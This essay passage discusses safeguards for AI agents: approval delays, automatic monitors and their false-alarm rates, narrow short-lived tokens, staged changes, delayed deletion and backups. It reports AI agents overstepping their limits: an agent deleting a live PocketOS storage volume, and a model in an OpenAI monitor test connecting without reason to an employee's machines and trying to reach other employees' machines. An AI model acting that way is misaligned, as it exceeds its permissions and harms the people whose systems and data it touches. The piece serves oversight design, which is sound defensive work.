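A filter can hold a tool call until a person or another program approves it. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) treats a language model's response time as a delay in a control loop. In a physical system, such a delay leaves less margin because the system keeps moving. But a stored file doesn't change while a request to delete it waits, so holding the call usually just postpones the action. A delay is more serious when halting an agent that is already acting, because the agent can do further harm in the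 meantime.

Approval time can still add up. Suppose a task takes 100 calls at three seconds each, or five minutes. If a person needed three minutes to approve each call, the time it took someone to acknowledge OpenAI's alert, approvals alone would take five hours. If only two of the calls delete or publish something, requiring approval just for those would add six minutes. But someone then has to decide in advance which calls are sensitive, and any sensitive call they miss goes through unchecked.

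The reviewer also needs to know what the call will do. The PocketOS command identified the storage volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a person asked to approve it would have had to look up whether the volume held live data and where the backups were. A useful approval request would state both. The log-based certificate described in the previous section would have blocked the call without needing a reviewer, if its predicates marked the volume as live and the logs held no evidence that deleting it was safe.

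Automatic monitors can review far more actions than people can, so their error rates matter more. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal tasks in which a model had previously taken actions it shouldn't have. The system caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. Because the tasks were chosen for past misbehaviour, the test reveals little about false alarms in ordinary work. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and a monitor wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless actions, it raises about 100 false alarms for every harmful action it could catch.

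In one of the missed cases, the model connected without good reason to other machines belonging to the employee it was working for. It also tried to connect to other employees' machines but failed, most likely because it had no access to them. If so, the permissions stopped an action that the monitor had missed.

### Permissions, staged changes and backups

Restricting a token's permissions doesn't require predicting what an agent will do or reacting in time. If the PocketOS token had covered only web domains, Railway would have rejected the deletion, whatever the agent's reasons. According to daily.dev, Railway now offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens and asks the customer to approve specific permissions. A short-lived token left in a file soon expires, so an agent that finds it later can't use it.

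Narrow permissions are less useful when the task requires dangerous ones. An agent that reorganises a live database needs to be able to delete parts of it. For such tasks, Railway provides *staged changes*, which the agent prepares but which take effect only when someone applies them. The reviewer can then check the combined result once. In the example of 100 calls, a single three-minute review would bring the total time to about eight minutes. The reviewer could also notice harm that isn't visible in any single call, such as deleting the original after a failed copy.

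Staging works only where the platform can hold the change back. If an agent has to order a part from a supplier and plan around the delivery date, it can't continue until the order has gone through.

A delayed deletion lets the agent continue while the data remains recoverable. In effect, Railway's 48-hour delay turns a sudden jump into a slow change, which gives people and monitors the time to react that most safety filters assume is available. The halt described above would use 35 seconds of that delay, and the two-and-a-half-hour wait for a manual stop would still leave more than 45 hours. The delay protects the data only if the agent's permissions don't let it shorten the delay or permanently erase the deleted data.

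Someone also has to notice the deletion within the 48 hours. PocketOS noticed at once, because its service stopped working. If an agent changed the prices in a few hundred old bookings, the service would keep running, and months might pass before anyone looked at those records. Delayed deletion wouldn't help, because the agent would have deleted nothing. The company would need a backup from before the change, stored where the agent couldn't reach it, and restoring it in full would erase every legitimate booking made since the backup.
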